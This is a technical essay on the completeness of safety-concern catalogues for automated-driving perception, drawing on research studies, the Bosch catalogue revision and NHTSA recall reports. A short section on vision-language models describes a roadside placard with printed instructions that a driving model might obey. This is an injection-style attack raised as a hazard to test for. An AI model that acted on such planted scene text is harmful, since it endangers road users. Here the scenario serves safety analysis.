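The first part proves little by itself. A bridge designer can safely ignore the positions of individual atoms in the steel. The second part is more serious for a learned network, because training produced the properties that its output depends on without anyone choosing them, and people find most of them counterintuitive.

The dispute can be put exactly. Let d(x) be the description of an image x, and let F(x) be 1 if the network fails on that image and 0 if it does not. The vocabulary describes the failures completely when

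d(x) = d(x′) ⟹ F(x) = F(x′),

so that two images with the same description always have the same outcome. A brittle network breaks this rule almost by definition, since its output can change when the meaning does not. For such a network, a description d can provide only a failure rate r(d). The share of the variation in failures that the vocabulary explains is

Var(r(d)) / Var(F).

Suppose a detector fails on 18% of images taken at dusk and 2% of those taken by day, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. The overall failure rate is 10%, so Var(F) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while Var(r(d)) = 0.08² = 0.0064. Dusk makes a failure nine times as likely and so belongs in the catalogue, yet it explains only 7% of the variation. The other 93% is variation among images with the same description in the catalogue. Some of it may come from conditions that people could easily name, such as the colour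 of a coat, and some from conditions that have no name.

Abrecht and colleagues still recommend using the ODD to decide where and when to record. They also recommend recording on varied real roads so that the data include details nobody specified. This works well for details that are common on those roads, but less well for rare ones.

### Missed vehicles in dense traffic

One way to find unlisted conditions is to look for scenes that the listed ones don't explain. Adee, Gansch and colleagues tried this in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021) with a car that had four LiDAR sensors, mostly on European motorways. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities.

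Experts drew the first diagram, in which the detector's misses depend on occlusion (something hides part of the object), truncation (the object is partly out of view) and reflection. Reflection depends on the road surface and the lighting, which both depend on the weather. The team filled in the tables by counting. If the detector missed 30 of 100 objects in the training data with a certain combination of conditions, the table entry was 30%.

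A program then searched separate test data for surprises. It counted an object as surprising if no more than 5% of the training objects had outcomes as improbable as its own, and it flagged a scene if more than 5% of the objects in it were surprising. On average it flagged fewer than 4% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine.

Experts looked at 62 scenes that the program had flagged for surprising misses. In 33 they could name a possible new triggering condition, most often traffic density or vehicle dimensions, and in the other 29 they could not. The team then added some of the proposed conditions to the diagram and checked whether the number of flagged scenes fell. They also tried removing one of the original conditions.

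| Change to the diagram | Effect studied | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add driving context (motorway or city) | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
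| Remove truncation | Missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

So the team's tests supported only one of the three new conditions, traffic density, as a cause of misses. A condition that experts can name in a flagged scene is a hypothesis that may well be wrong. The 29 unexplained scenes are equally weak evidence that some failures cannot be described in human terms, because a 5% threshold flags some scenes by chance. Adee and colleagues say only that the experts had no explanation, which leaves open whether one exists.

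They also warn that the improved diagram may still be incomplete. Their example is their own best result, traffic density, which could pass every test and satisfy the experts even if its apparent effect came from a third variable missing from the diagram.

Suppose the missing variable is whether another vehicle is very close, because the detector tends to merge two neighbouring vehicles into one. It misses 20% of vehicles that have a close neighbour and 2% of the rest. If half of all vehicles in dense traffic have a close neighbour, the miss rate there is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. If a tenth do in light traffic, the rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. Adding traffic density to the diagram would make its predictions much better, although density has no effect of its own. But for eight new cars carried by a lorry along an empty motorway, the diagram would predict the light-traffic miss rate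 of 3.8%, when the true rate is 20% because each car has a close neighbour.

The experts noted "cars loaded on a trailer" in five of the flagged scenes, but the team had no labels for that condition and could not test it. The missing variable in this example has an ordinary name. The experiment therefore shows how a list can be incomplete after a successful search, but it provides much less evidence about whether human vocabulary is adequate.

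### Failure groups that software finds

In a more direct test, software groups the failures without any list, and people then say what the images in each group have in common. Most such programs use a neural network to represent each image as a long series of numbers, then look for clusters of similar images on which the perception network makes many errors.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these programs with a search that uses a list. The model had to recognise a person in each of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and was right 94.4% of the time. People had already labelled the photographs with 40 attributes. A search through pairs of attributes showed that the model did worst on people in hats and failed on 69% of the women in hats. Many of its wrong answers were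 "artifact", probably because of the hat.

The three programs that used no list also found groups with high error rates. The worst group found by Spotlight, one of the three, had 4,050 photographs and an error rate of 92%. But Gannamaneni and colleagues could not easily tell what set any of the three groups apart. They measured the overlap with the five worst groups from the list by dividing the number of photographs in both groups by the number in either, and got values between 0.11 and 0.32. They suggest that the programs might be finding weaknesses outside the listed attributes.

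The published figures for Spotlight suggest the opposite. One of the listed groups contains the 9,795 people who wear a hat and are not bald, and its overlap with Spotlight's group is 0.31. If I is the number of photographs in both, then I / (4,050 + 9,795 − I) = 0.31, so I is about 3,280. About 81% of Spotlight's group therefore wear hats, compared with about 5% of all the photographs. The overlap looks low mainly because the groups differ in size, which limits it to at most 0.41. A word already on the list describes most of what Spotlight found, though people who looked at the pictures had trouble identifying it. The same calculation gives only 36% for the program DOMINO, whose group of 11,726 photographs contains 64% of all the model's errors and probably mixes several causes.

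People's explanations of such groups need checking. *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a 2023 user study with 15 participants, found that people could form wrong hypotheses even about a group of visibly similar images, and that different people explained the same group differently. *VISLIX* (2025) gives written explanations for groups of errors in person detection, and dim light, blur and occlusion recur throughout them. Common lists of hazards already include these conditions, but an explanation shared by several groups leaves out whatever separated them.

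The number of error groups that people can name also depends on how finely a program divides the errors, so the count is less informative than it seems. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours several small, uniform groups over one large one because a broad group can hide distinct kinds of failure.

The evidence that most favours human terms comes from *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its program starts from sentences instead of clusters. A language model lists likely difficulties from general knowledge, and captions of image regions supply other descriptions. The program keeps a description if errors become more frequent as images fit it better. To test the program, the team at Apple pooled the errors of four object detectors on about 12,000 images, and three researchers sorted those errors into 21 named patterns.

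The program produced 102 descriptions. A language model judged that 74% of them matched one of the researchers' patterns, and that they covered 19 of the 21 patterns (90%). An earlier program that combined single tags produced 3,666 groups, of which 36% matched, and recovered 71% of the patterns. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a bicycle partly hidden by a person. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not show which of the two is in front. An ordinary phrase may therefore describe a failure that a list of tags cannot.

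The 90% applies only to named failures, because the team replaced every error outside the named patterns with the correct answer before the test. It does not show that people can name 90% of failures. The replacement allows a clean comparison between programs, but it removes the unnamed failures, which are the ones that matter here. It also leaves the unmatched quarter of the descriptions in doubt, since some could be real weaknesses that the researchers overlooked. Zhang and colleagues say that the possible descriptions are open-ended and that their program may not find them all. The descriptions from general knowledge and those from the images overlapped by only 14%, which suggests that a list written in advance would have missed many patterns in the data.

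Neither experiment shows whether a group found in one model turns up in another, because Zhang and colleagues pooled the errors of their detectors and Gannamaneni and colleagues tested each of their three driving models on a different data set. Studies that begin with named conditions do find effects that are stable across models. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that every pedestrian detector tested missed people more often when their legs were together than when they were apart. People with their legs together are often standing at a crossing. Leg position can be described in a few words, though few engineers would think of putting it in an ODD.

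Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how well a few attributes can predict failure. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. They then used a statistical model to predict this result (both, camera only, LiDAR only or neither) from the object's distance, direction, type, size, visibility and number of laser points. The model scored 0.69 overall, where 1 is perfect, with 0.81 for objects that both detectors missed and 0.45 for those that only the camera found.

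The pattern was fairly stable. With each of three camera detectors, pedestrians were more than twice as likely as cars to be found only by the camera. On two data sets from other vehicles, the statistical model also scored about 90% as high as versions trained on those data. So a few attributes explain a good deal, and the explanation carries over to other vehicles. The rest could be due to lighting, which the team did not include, or to something that has no name, and the score does not show which.

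### What a missing tag hides

Coverage scores leave out anything without a tag, as de Gelder and colleagues' motorway tags left out rain. Roßberg and colleagues object that measures based on predefined tags therefore cannot detect unknown scenarios. Suppose engineers tag images by time of day, weather and type of road user, and collect plenty of examples of every combination. Low sun reflected in a puddle has no tag, so coverage is 100% whether the data contain a thousand such reflections or none.

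Running the network on the images adds information, but it may not be enough to identify the cause of the failures. If puddle reflections occur in 1% of the images for every combination of tags and always cause a miss, they raise the failure rate by about one percentage point for every combination, so none stands out. A team that compares the combinations will conclude that the detector is slightly worse than expected in general, and will have no reason to suspect the reflections.

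A tag can also be too broad. Cao and colleagues point out that labelling a whole scene "rain" cannot explain why the camera detector finds one pedestrian and misses another. To explain that, they would need the exposure or reflectance of each object, which no data set records. Software that assigns tags makes mistakes too. Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to tag pedestrians in driving data. Judging by small samples that people checked, it recognised only 30% of the brightly dressed pedestrians in one data set and 23% in another.

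False alarms are even harder to tag. Engineers need a vocabulary for pedestrians to describe the ones a detector misses, but they would need a vocabulary for most other objects in a street, and for parts of those objects, to describe everything it might mistake for a pedestrian. Gannamaneni and colleagues give this as a reason for limiting their study to misses.

### Brittleness as an entry for failures without a name

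Defenders of catalogues can reply that a list can cover a failure without describing it. "Brittleness", which is on the list by Abrecht and colleagues, applies both to a network that fails in fog and to one that fails because of an indescribable pattern of pixels. A catalogue that lists kinds of underlying issue, as theirs does, can therefore be complete even if people have no words for some of the conditions that trigger failures.

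This reply is sound if the entry leads to work that helps with failures nobody can describe. Some remedies do help with such failures, such as adding a second type of sensor. In the data from Cao and colleagues, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects within 10 metres and the LiDAR detector missed 15.6%, but only 5.2% were missed by both. A vehicle that accepted a detection from either would have missed a third as many nearby objects as with LiDAR alone, and nobody would have needed to know the reason for any miss. It would also have had more false alarms, which Cao and colleagues did not count. If the two detectors had failed independently, both would have missed only 0.187 × 0.156 = 2.9% of the objects, so some causes of failure affect both.

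Engineers can't tell from the word "brittleness" where to look for failures. Abrecht and colleagues cite a network that detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey. A monkey with a guitar is easy to describe and test, but nobody would think of it from that word.

A specific description can also make repairs more effective. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on all the bicycle images in a large collection, and its average precision for bicycles, a standard score out of 100, rose from 27.2 to 28.6. When they gave extra weight to images in which a person partly blocked the view of a bicycle, it rose to 33.6. The second run also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the improvement.

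### A test that could settle the question

None of these experiments counts the failures that remain after people have named everything they can. An experiment that did so might run as follows:

1. Researchers collect failures from several networks on new data and keep all of them, including those that make no sense to anyone.
2. One team groups the failures and describes each group in words.
3. A second team, which has seen only the descriptions, collects new images to match.
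4. A description counts if the networks fail on the new images about as often as on the original group.
5. The researchers compare the share of failures that these descriptions predict with the share that a program can predict from the raw sensor data.

The last step matters because some failures may be unpredictable by any means. If the program can predict 80% of failures and the descriptions 75%, human terms lose very little, and it makes sense to keep working on lists of conditions. If the descriptions still predict only 30% after the vocabulary doubles, and other teams get the same result with other networks, lists of conditions miss more than half of the predictable failures.

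As testing continues, researchers could track the failures that no one has named. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide a method for AI agents such as coding assistants that gives an upper bound on the probability that the next trial will produce a new kind of failure. Unlike the standard Good-Turing estimate, the bound stays valid if developers check it after every trial and stop when they like the result. Developers also choose what counts as new. For example, they can count a failure as new if no existing remedy would fix it, which doesn't require describing the failure. For perception, researchers could run the method once with that rule and once counting a failure as new if no existing description fits it. A large gap between the two bounds would mean that engineers can fix many failures they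 cannot describe.

Li and colleagues prove that the probability of a new kind of failure eventually falls to zero if the possible outputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Digital images meet this condition, but the proof gives little reassurance because it holds even if no two failures have anything in common. Exact repeats do not count as new, and every possible case eventually recurs. With 10^739,811 possible versions of one small greyscale image, that could take longer than the age of the universe. It would be more useful to know how fast the probability falls over the first few thousand failures.

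If the experiment found that human terms describe the failures well, that finding would apply to the networks and roads tested. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because people can add new terms. Most lists of conditions would have lacked "legs together", for example, until somebody thought of measuring how pedestrians stand.

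## Whether later discoveries fit the published catalogues

If a catalogue contains every kind of safety concern, whatever goes wrong after its publication should fall under an existing entry. Testing this prediction takes years, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine or describe hazards in advance.

Engineers have to decide beforehand what "fall under" means. The strict reading of "covers", which depends on the work an entry calls for, gives a usable rule. A later finding is a new instance of an old kind if engineers could have caught it by doing the work under an existing entry more thoroughly, and a new kind if they would have needed to do different work. Electric scooters were a new instance of an old kind, because a team that regularly compared its training data with current streets, as "distributional shift over time" requires, would have noticed them.

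### From nine concerns to fourteen

The best-documented case is Bosch's revision of its catalogue. Abrecht and colleagues published a table tracing their fourteen concerns back to the nine that Willers and colleagues listed four years earlier.

| Concern in 2020 | Concern in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Same |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | Same |
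| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Same |
| Brittleness of DNNs | Brittleness | Same |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Same |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Same |
| Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD; insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD; susceptibility to data biases; domain mismatch | Split into four |
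| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Extended |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Extended |
| – | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | New |
| – | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |

All nine earlier concerns remain, and twelve of the fourteen later entries (86%) descend from them. If the team had not split the concern about data distribution, the share would have been nine of eleven (82%), and the same two entries would still have had no predecessor.

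The first new entry concerns training. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the 2020 catalogue treated the process that produces a network's parameters as a black box. The catalogue therefore had no entry for the choices developers make in that process, such as which loss function (the formula that training minimises) to use. A standard loss function penalises mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck.

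Willers and colleagues knew of the problem in 2020, since their review of earlier work mentions that average losses do not fully suit safety applications. They also recommend adversarial training as one of only two reasonably effective defences against deliberately misleading inputs. Abrecht and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Yin and others that such training can worsen performance on ordinary images or weaken a network against other disturbances. So the original catalogue recommended a remedy whose side effects had already been published, and none of its nine entries covered checking for side effects of training.

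The second new entry is misalignment of intention, specification and implementation. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that one could leave intentions and requirements out of a list about networks and assign them to systems engineers. They included the entry because nobody implements a network's behaviour directly. Two networks can score equally well on their loss functions and still have quite different weaknesses that are not obvious.

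Both omissions came from how the compilers defined the scope of their subject. Willers and colleagues wanted the 2020 list to support the release of a vehicle, and a badly chosen loss function can lead to a missed pedestrian whichever department is responsible for it. The list was arguably complete only for a finished network, considered apart from its training and requirements. A catalogue's statement of scope is therefore a good place to start looking for missing entries.

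### Whether a split is an omission

The concern that later became four entries was already broad. In discussing it, Willers and colleagues mention over- and under-representation in the data and cameras mounted at slightly different angles, as well as the risk of overlooking relevant conditions. A reader in 2020 would have found at least a hint of all four later entries there.

Comparing the work that the two versions require shows that limited specifiability and insufficient coverage are refinements, because both entries require much the same work as the 2020 catalogue. Under that catalogue, developers should list the important conditions in the ODD, including mounting tolerances and sensor ageing, and check how often each occurs in the data. They should then search the raw data for gaps that the list did not reveal.

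The other two go further. Under data biases, Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding examples of a scarce case can make the network worse at other cases, whereas the 2020 catalogue presents adding data for missing aspects only as a way to improve the network. Domain mismatch includes training on simulated images. Willers and colleagues warned that images which look realistic to people can still give meaningless results, but only in a footnote on testing, where someone assembling training data could easily overlook it. Both are partial omissions from the 2020 catalogue, even though its heading was broad enough to cover them.

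A split can also help without adding any content. The four entries now fall into two categories, open-world context and data preparation, and the categories are meant partly to let teams divide the work. Under a single heading, the data engineers and the systems engineers may each assume that the other team is checking for a mismatch between cameras.

Entries can also grow without splitting, so the number of new headings understates how much was missing from the original catalogue. Abrecht and colleagues classify brittleness as unchanged, but their description adds detections that come and go between nearly identical video frames. Safety-agnostic evaluation now includes outputs that arrive too late to be useful, which Sämann and colleagues had listed separately in 2020 under lack of efficiency. An engineer who followed Bosch's original advice on metrics would have had no particular reason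 to measure delay.

### Four failures on American roads

The revision tests the nine concerns only against expert opinion, and two of the experts had helped write the concerns. Failures in traffic are a more independent test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, publishes manufacturers' recall reports and summaries of its own investigations. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, left the cause field empty in all the reports discussed here, so matching its failures to catalogue entries requires some inference.

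In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency was still gathering evidence in July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

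The catalogue covers this hazard well. Its entry on brittleness explicitly includes changes in lighting and weather, and its entry on uncertainty quantification covers a system that fails to detect how unreliable its output has become. An engineer using these entries would have tested the system in low sun and checked whether its confidence fell. Tesla evidently knew of the hazard, because it built software to detect degraded camera images when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The difficulty was making that software good enough. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

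The move away from radar is harder to place in the catalogue. Abrecht and colleagues recommend combining sensors as a remedy for brittleness, but they assume that the set of sensors stays fixed, so no entry covers what happens when a developer removes one. NHTSA does not conclude that radar would have prevented the crashes. But removing a safeguard can reopen a concern that engineers had marked as resolved, and nothing in this catalogue would prompt them to check.

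Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says this happened because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

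The nearest entry, insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD, would have quickly led an engineer to consider roadworks, since every driver knows them. It would have helped less with the details, because a team could collect thousands of images of city roadworks and mark the condition as covered without including a closed freeway lane with wide gaps between the cones and another hazard for the vehicle to avoid.

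Waymo installed new software in June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The company issued another recall and temporarily took its vehicles off freeways. By then the hazard already had a name, a recall number and a software update. A catalogue entry can identify the right hazard without telling engineers how to check that they have dealt with it.

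Another recall concerned chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers sixteen collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded. If detection was the cause, insufficient coverage and the long tail both apply, but neither would have led anyone to think of a chain hanging across a driveway, one of thousands of objects a data set might lack. A HAZOP grid that paired an object's size with the guide word "less" would have come closer, because it would have prompted analysts to consider very thin objects. Waymo says its safety processes had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA's investigation, but does not say how.

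The fourth failure is a borderline case of a perception failure. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its vehicles predict what other road users intend to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some vehicles then stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights stopped flashing. The new predictions led the system to classify its own vehicle as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and an existing feature directed it to stop blocking them. No collisions resulted, but Waymo linked twelve traffic citations to the problem.

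The cameras may have detected the bus and its lights perfectly, and the 2020 catalogue has no entry for a case like that. The closest entry in the 2024 catalogue is misalignment of intention, specification and implementation, but an engineer would have found the fault only by testing the new predictions together with the older feature. Thomas's tables of unsafe commands would have been more useful, because a row can pair the command "drive on" with the context "school bus stopped with lights flashing", where the command is dangerous whatever causes the software to give it.

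This fix may not have been enough either. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its …* reports that NHTSA reopened the question in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the new software.

### How hindsight favours broad entries

All four failures fit somewhere in the 2024 catalogue, but that is weak evidence that the catalogue predicted them. Someone who reads a recall report first and then looks for a suitable entry has fourteen headings to choose from, and several are broad enough to fit almost anything.

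Such a match is weak evidence of completeness by the measure that Assurance 2.0 takes from I. J. Good. Suppose that an incomplete catalogue with broad headings would seem to fit 95% of later failures. Four matches then multiply the odds that the catalogue is complete by (1 / 0.95)⁴, or about 1.23, which raises a probability of 50% to 55%. If the matching rule were so strict that an incomplete catalogue fitted only half of all failures, four matches would multiply the odds by 2⁴ = 16 and raise the probability from 50% to 94%.

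A team can make the rule strict by writing a dated list, before release, of the tests it would run under each entry. For each later failure, reviewers check whether any of those tests would have exposed it. Under this rule, the chains fall under "insufficient coverage" only if somebody had written "thin barriers across the lane", or something close to it, before the first collision. A single failure that none of the tests would have exposed refutes the claim of completeness at that level of detail.

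Decoys would also help. The reviewers could receive a mix of real perception failures and failures with other causes, without being told which were which. Waymo's recall for flooded roads would make a good decoy, because the perception system had worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied vehicle detected water that might be impassable on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. If reviewers find an entry for the flood as easily as for the chains, finding an entry is only weak evidence that a failure fits the catalogue.

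Even a strict rule can be applied only to recorded failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The failures least likely to be recorded may also be the ones the catalogue fits worst, because a company can search its data only for events it can describe.

### What end-to-end driving adds

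The 2024 catalogue's own scope statement covers perception networks that learn from labelled examples, including variants in which software produces some of the labels. It excludes recurrent networks, which carry information over from earlier inputs, and tasks in which a network's output affects its next input. Abrecht and colleagues add that end-to-end driving brings further learning methods and challenges. In an end-to-end system, one model turns sensor data into a planned path or steering and braking, without first passing a list of objects to separate planning software.

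The most important change is the feedback loop. An end-to-end model that steers slightly too far to the right changes its own next camera image. If it learned by imitating careful human drivers, it may have few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb, and its next output may be worse. Suppose the model makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a drift from which the car doesn't recover. If the chances are independent, the probability that this has happened within one minute is

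1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8%,

and within ten minutes it is about 45%. A test on recorded drives would show an error rate of only 0.01%, because the recording continues along the human driver's path whatever the model outputs.

This is a new kind of concern, although it resembles distributional shift and domain mismatch in that the model receives inputs unlike its training data. The work under those entries would not reveal it, because the streets, the season and the cameras could all match the training data exactly. To find it, developers have to let the model drive, in simulation or on a test track, and watch where its own decisions take it. Abrecht and colleagues list two sorts of distributional shift separately, and by the same reasoning a shift that the model itself causes deserves a third entry.

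Memory adds less to the catalogue. A recurrent network that mistakes a parked trailer for empty road might carry the mistake forward for ten seconds. An ordinary test for missed objects would catch this if the engineers ran it on whole video sequences instead of separate images, though a test for flickering detections would not, because the wrong output is steady. Testing whole sequences is a more thorough version of the testing already in the catalogue, so the persistent mistake is a new example of a known kind of hazard.

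Changing what a model learns from also produces mostly new instances of known kinds of hazard. When a model imitates people, recorded driving replaces the labels, and a driver who rolls through stop signs supplies wrong ones. When a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, developers can reward the wrong thing, such as progress along the route with too little weight on other people's safety. The entry "misalignment of intention, specification and implementation" covers that mistake, but it dates only from 2024. A badly chosen reward would have been a new kind of hazard compared with the nine concerns of 2020.

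End-to-end models also remove a point at which engineers can check a system. The catalogue assumes that a perception component has its own outputs, so engineers can check whether it reported a pedestrian. If an end-to-end model fails to brake for a pedestrian, its developers may be unable to tell whether it missed the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly. "Incomprehensibility" describes this difficulty adequately, but the usual remedy of testing perception separately no longer works unless developers also train the model to output its detections and show that its driving decisions depend on them.

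### What vision-language models add

Some problems with vision-language models are familiar. A model may give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing, which is brittleness to changes in wording instead of pixels. Its training data may also include web images that a car maker later uses for testing. This is leakage, but the car maker can't prevent it by separating the data, because another company chose the training images. The car maker can still record new test images after the model's training has ended.

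Written instructions in a scene pose a different problem from brittleness to adversarial patches. A vision-language model receives its developers' instructions as text, and it can also read text in the camera image. If a roadside placard said that the lane was closed and that vehicles must turn left, the model might follow it. The model would have read the placard correctly, and the placard changes the meaning of the scene, which an adversarial patch does not. Training the model to resist misleading patterns would not teach it whose instructions to follow.

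Obeying the wrong text is therefore a second candidate for a new kind of concern. Developers cannot remove it by making the model ignore all writing, because some signs have to be obeyed. Waymo's vehicles, for example, entered the roadworks in Phoenix after failing to recognise ramp-closure signs. A model that acts on written instructions has to distinguish a sign the highway authority put up from one anybody could have printed, and none of the fourteen entries calls for testing this.

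## How the arguments combine in one safety case

Engineers can combine all four arguments for completeness with a statistical bound and in-service monitoring in one safety case. In an invented example, with illustrative figures, a city runs six driverless shuttles on two fixed routes with 14 pedestrian crossings. The shuttles run only in daylight and at no more than 20 km/h. A deep network detects pedestrians in images from a front camera, and a laser scanner separately triggers an emergency stop if anything is close ahead.

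*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a real safety case for a similar component in SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians on rural roads. It includes all 34 documents that its method requires. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. The simulator contains only pedestrians that somebody programmed, but anyone might walk in front of the city's shuttles.

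### Four claims about one detector

The shuttle team could write the completeness claim in four ways:

| Claim | Reference set | Grain | Date (2026) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue contains every way of missing a pedestrian that the HAZOP grid describes | Dangerous meanings of 60 parameters × 17 guide words = 1,020 pairs | One deviation of one parameter | 12 June | A grid that three analysts filled in separately |
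| The catalogue has an entry for everything on three other lists | Hazards that such teams can find | Headings such as "brittleness" | 31 July | A table of matches, with a matching rule chosen beforehand |
| The catalogue covers every condition that the ODD describes | 4 light levels × 3 rain levels × 3 levels of crowding × 14 crossings = 504 combinations | One combination | 1 September | A test result for each combination |
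| The team has answered every known doubt about omissions | 46 doubts in a log | One doubt about one named claim | 25 September | The log, with each answer and the name of whoever raised the doubt |

The dates matter because a combined claim is only as up to date as its oldest part. If a firm starts renting out electric scooters along the routes in August, the ODD can include them, but the June grid will not.

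The most serious doubt about the grid is that its model may lack a parameter. If posture is not among the 60 parameters, for example, no pair prompts the analysts to consider someone lying in the road. The team can fill that gap by adding posture and examining the 17 new pairs, but it can't use the grid to rule out other missing parameters.

The main weakness of the comparison with other lists is that those lists may share a source. If the team chose the Bosch catalogue of 2024, the Siemens list of 2023 and the list used in the driverless-train study, all three would be related. Schnitzer and colleagues took the train list from the Siemens list, which they describe as an expansion of Bosch's 2020 list. The team can largely resolve this doubt by getting new lists from groups that have not seen the others, such as accident investigators and a disability organisation.

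The main doubt about the ODD is whether its description leaves out something that affects detection. The team can resolve this doubt for the routes, hours and speed, which the operator controls, but not fully for pedestrians, because the operator can't decide what they wear, carry or ride.

The quality of the log of doubts depends on the critics who contributed to it, and answering all 46 doubts doesn't show that there are no others.

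### Replacing "nothing is missing" with a measured remainder

None of the four claims can establish that the catalogue leaves nothing out. The combined argument does not depend on that premise if it divides the causes of missed pedestrians into those in the catalogue and all others, because this division covers every cause by definition.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use a similar device in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. When they split an argument over two hazards, they add a third case for the hazards occurring together and suggest treating it as "everything else". In the shuttle case, "everything else" has a measurement, the rate at which the detector misses people for any reason.

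The parts then have different jobs:

1. The ODD fixes the scope: these routes, hours, speeds and cameras.
2. The grid supplies entries within that scope, and the team writes at least one test for each.
3. The other lists test the grid. If they include poor labelling and the grid does not, the team should add a grid for the development process, which may reveal related omissions.
4. The log records doubts about omissions. The cards designed by Gohar and colleagues have fields for the claim affected, the event that triggers the doubt, and its date and status, so an assessor can see which doubts were open on a given day.
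5. The statistical bound limits the risk from causes that are not in the catalogue. If the detector misses nobody in 30,000 independent encounters, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000.
6. Monitoring in service tells the operator when to reopen the claim. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires field monitoring both to check the estimate of risk and to identify new risks.

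Fixed routes weaken the bound because many of the same people use them every day. If the 30,000 encounters involve only 2,000 individuals, the bound for hazards that depend on the person, such as an unusual walking aid, is closer to 1 in 670.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in a divided claim as an average, weighting each part by its share of the risk. Suppose the team is 95% confident about the listed causes and 70% confident about the unlisted ones. If unlisted causes carry 10% of the risk, overall confidence is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If they carry 40%, overall confidence is 85%. The team can roughly estimate the weight of unlisted causes from the share of misses in early trials that fitted no entry.

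The weighted average gives a long catalogue a higher confidence figure than Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method, which multiplied together the confidence in every subclaim. They no longer recommend that method for general use, because it gives very low figures for any large argument. They still multiply the weighted average by the confidence in the side-claim, so a doubtful premise about completeness limits confidence in the whole case.

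### One omission that affects every part

Suppose the ODD defines a pedestrian as a person standing or walking. One route passes a hospital, and sooner or later somebody will collapse in the road.

| Part of the argument | Effect of the definition |
|---|---|
| ODD | The description omits people lying down, although they can be on the routes |
| Grid | The analysts take their parameters from the ODD and do not include posture |
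| Other lists | "Rare cases" on another list seems to match an existing entry, so nobody sees a gap |
| Log of doubts | Critics working from the ODD ask only about people who stand or walk |
| Statistical bound | Labellers do not mark the person as a pedestrian, so the test records no miss |
| Monitoring | The scanner's beam passes 40 cm above the road, so it triggers neither a stop nor a report |

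The bound was meant to cover any hazard the catalogue omits, but in this case the test omits the same hazard, so running it for another million encounters would not help.

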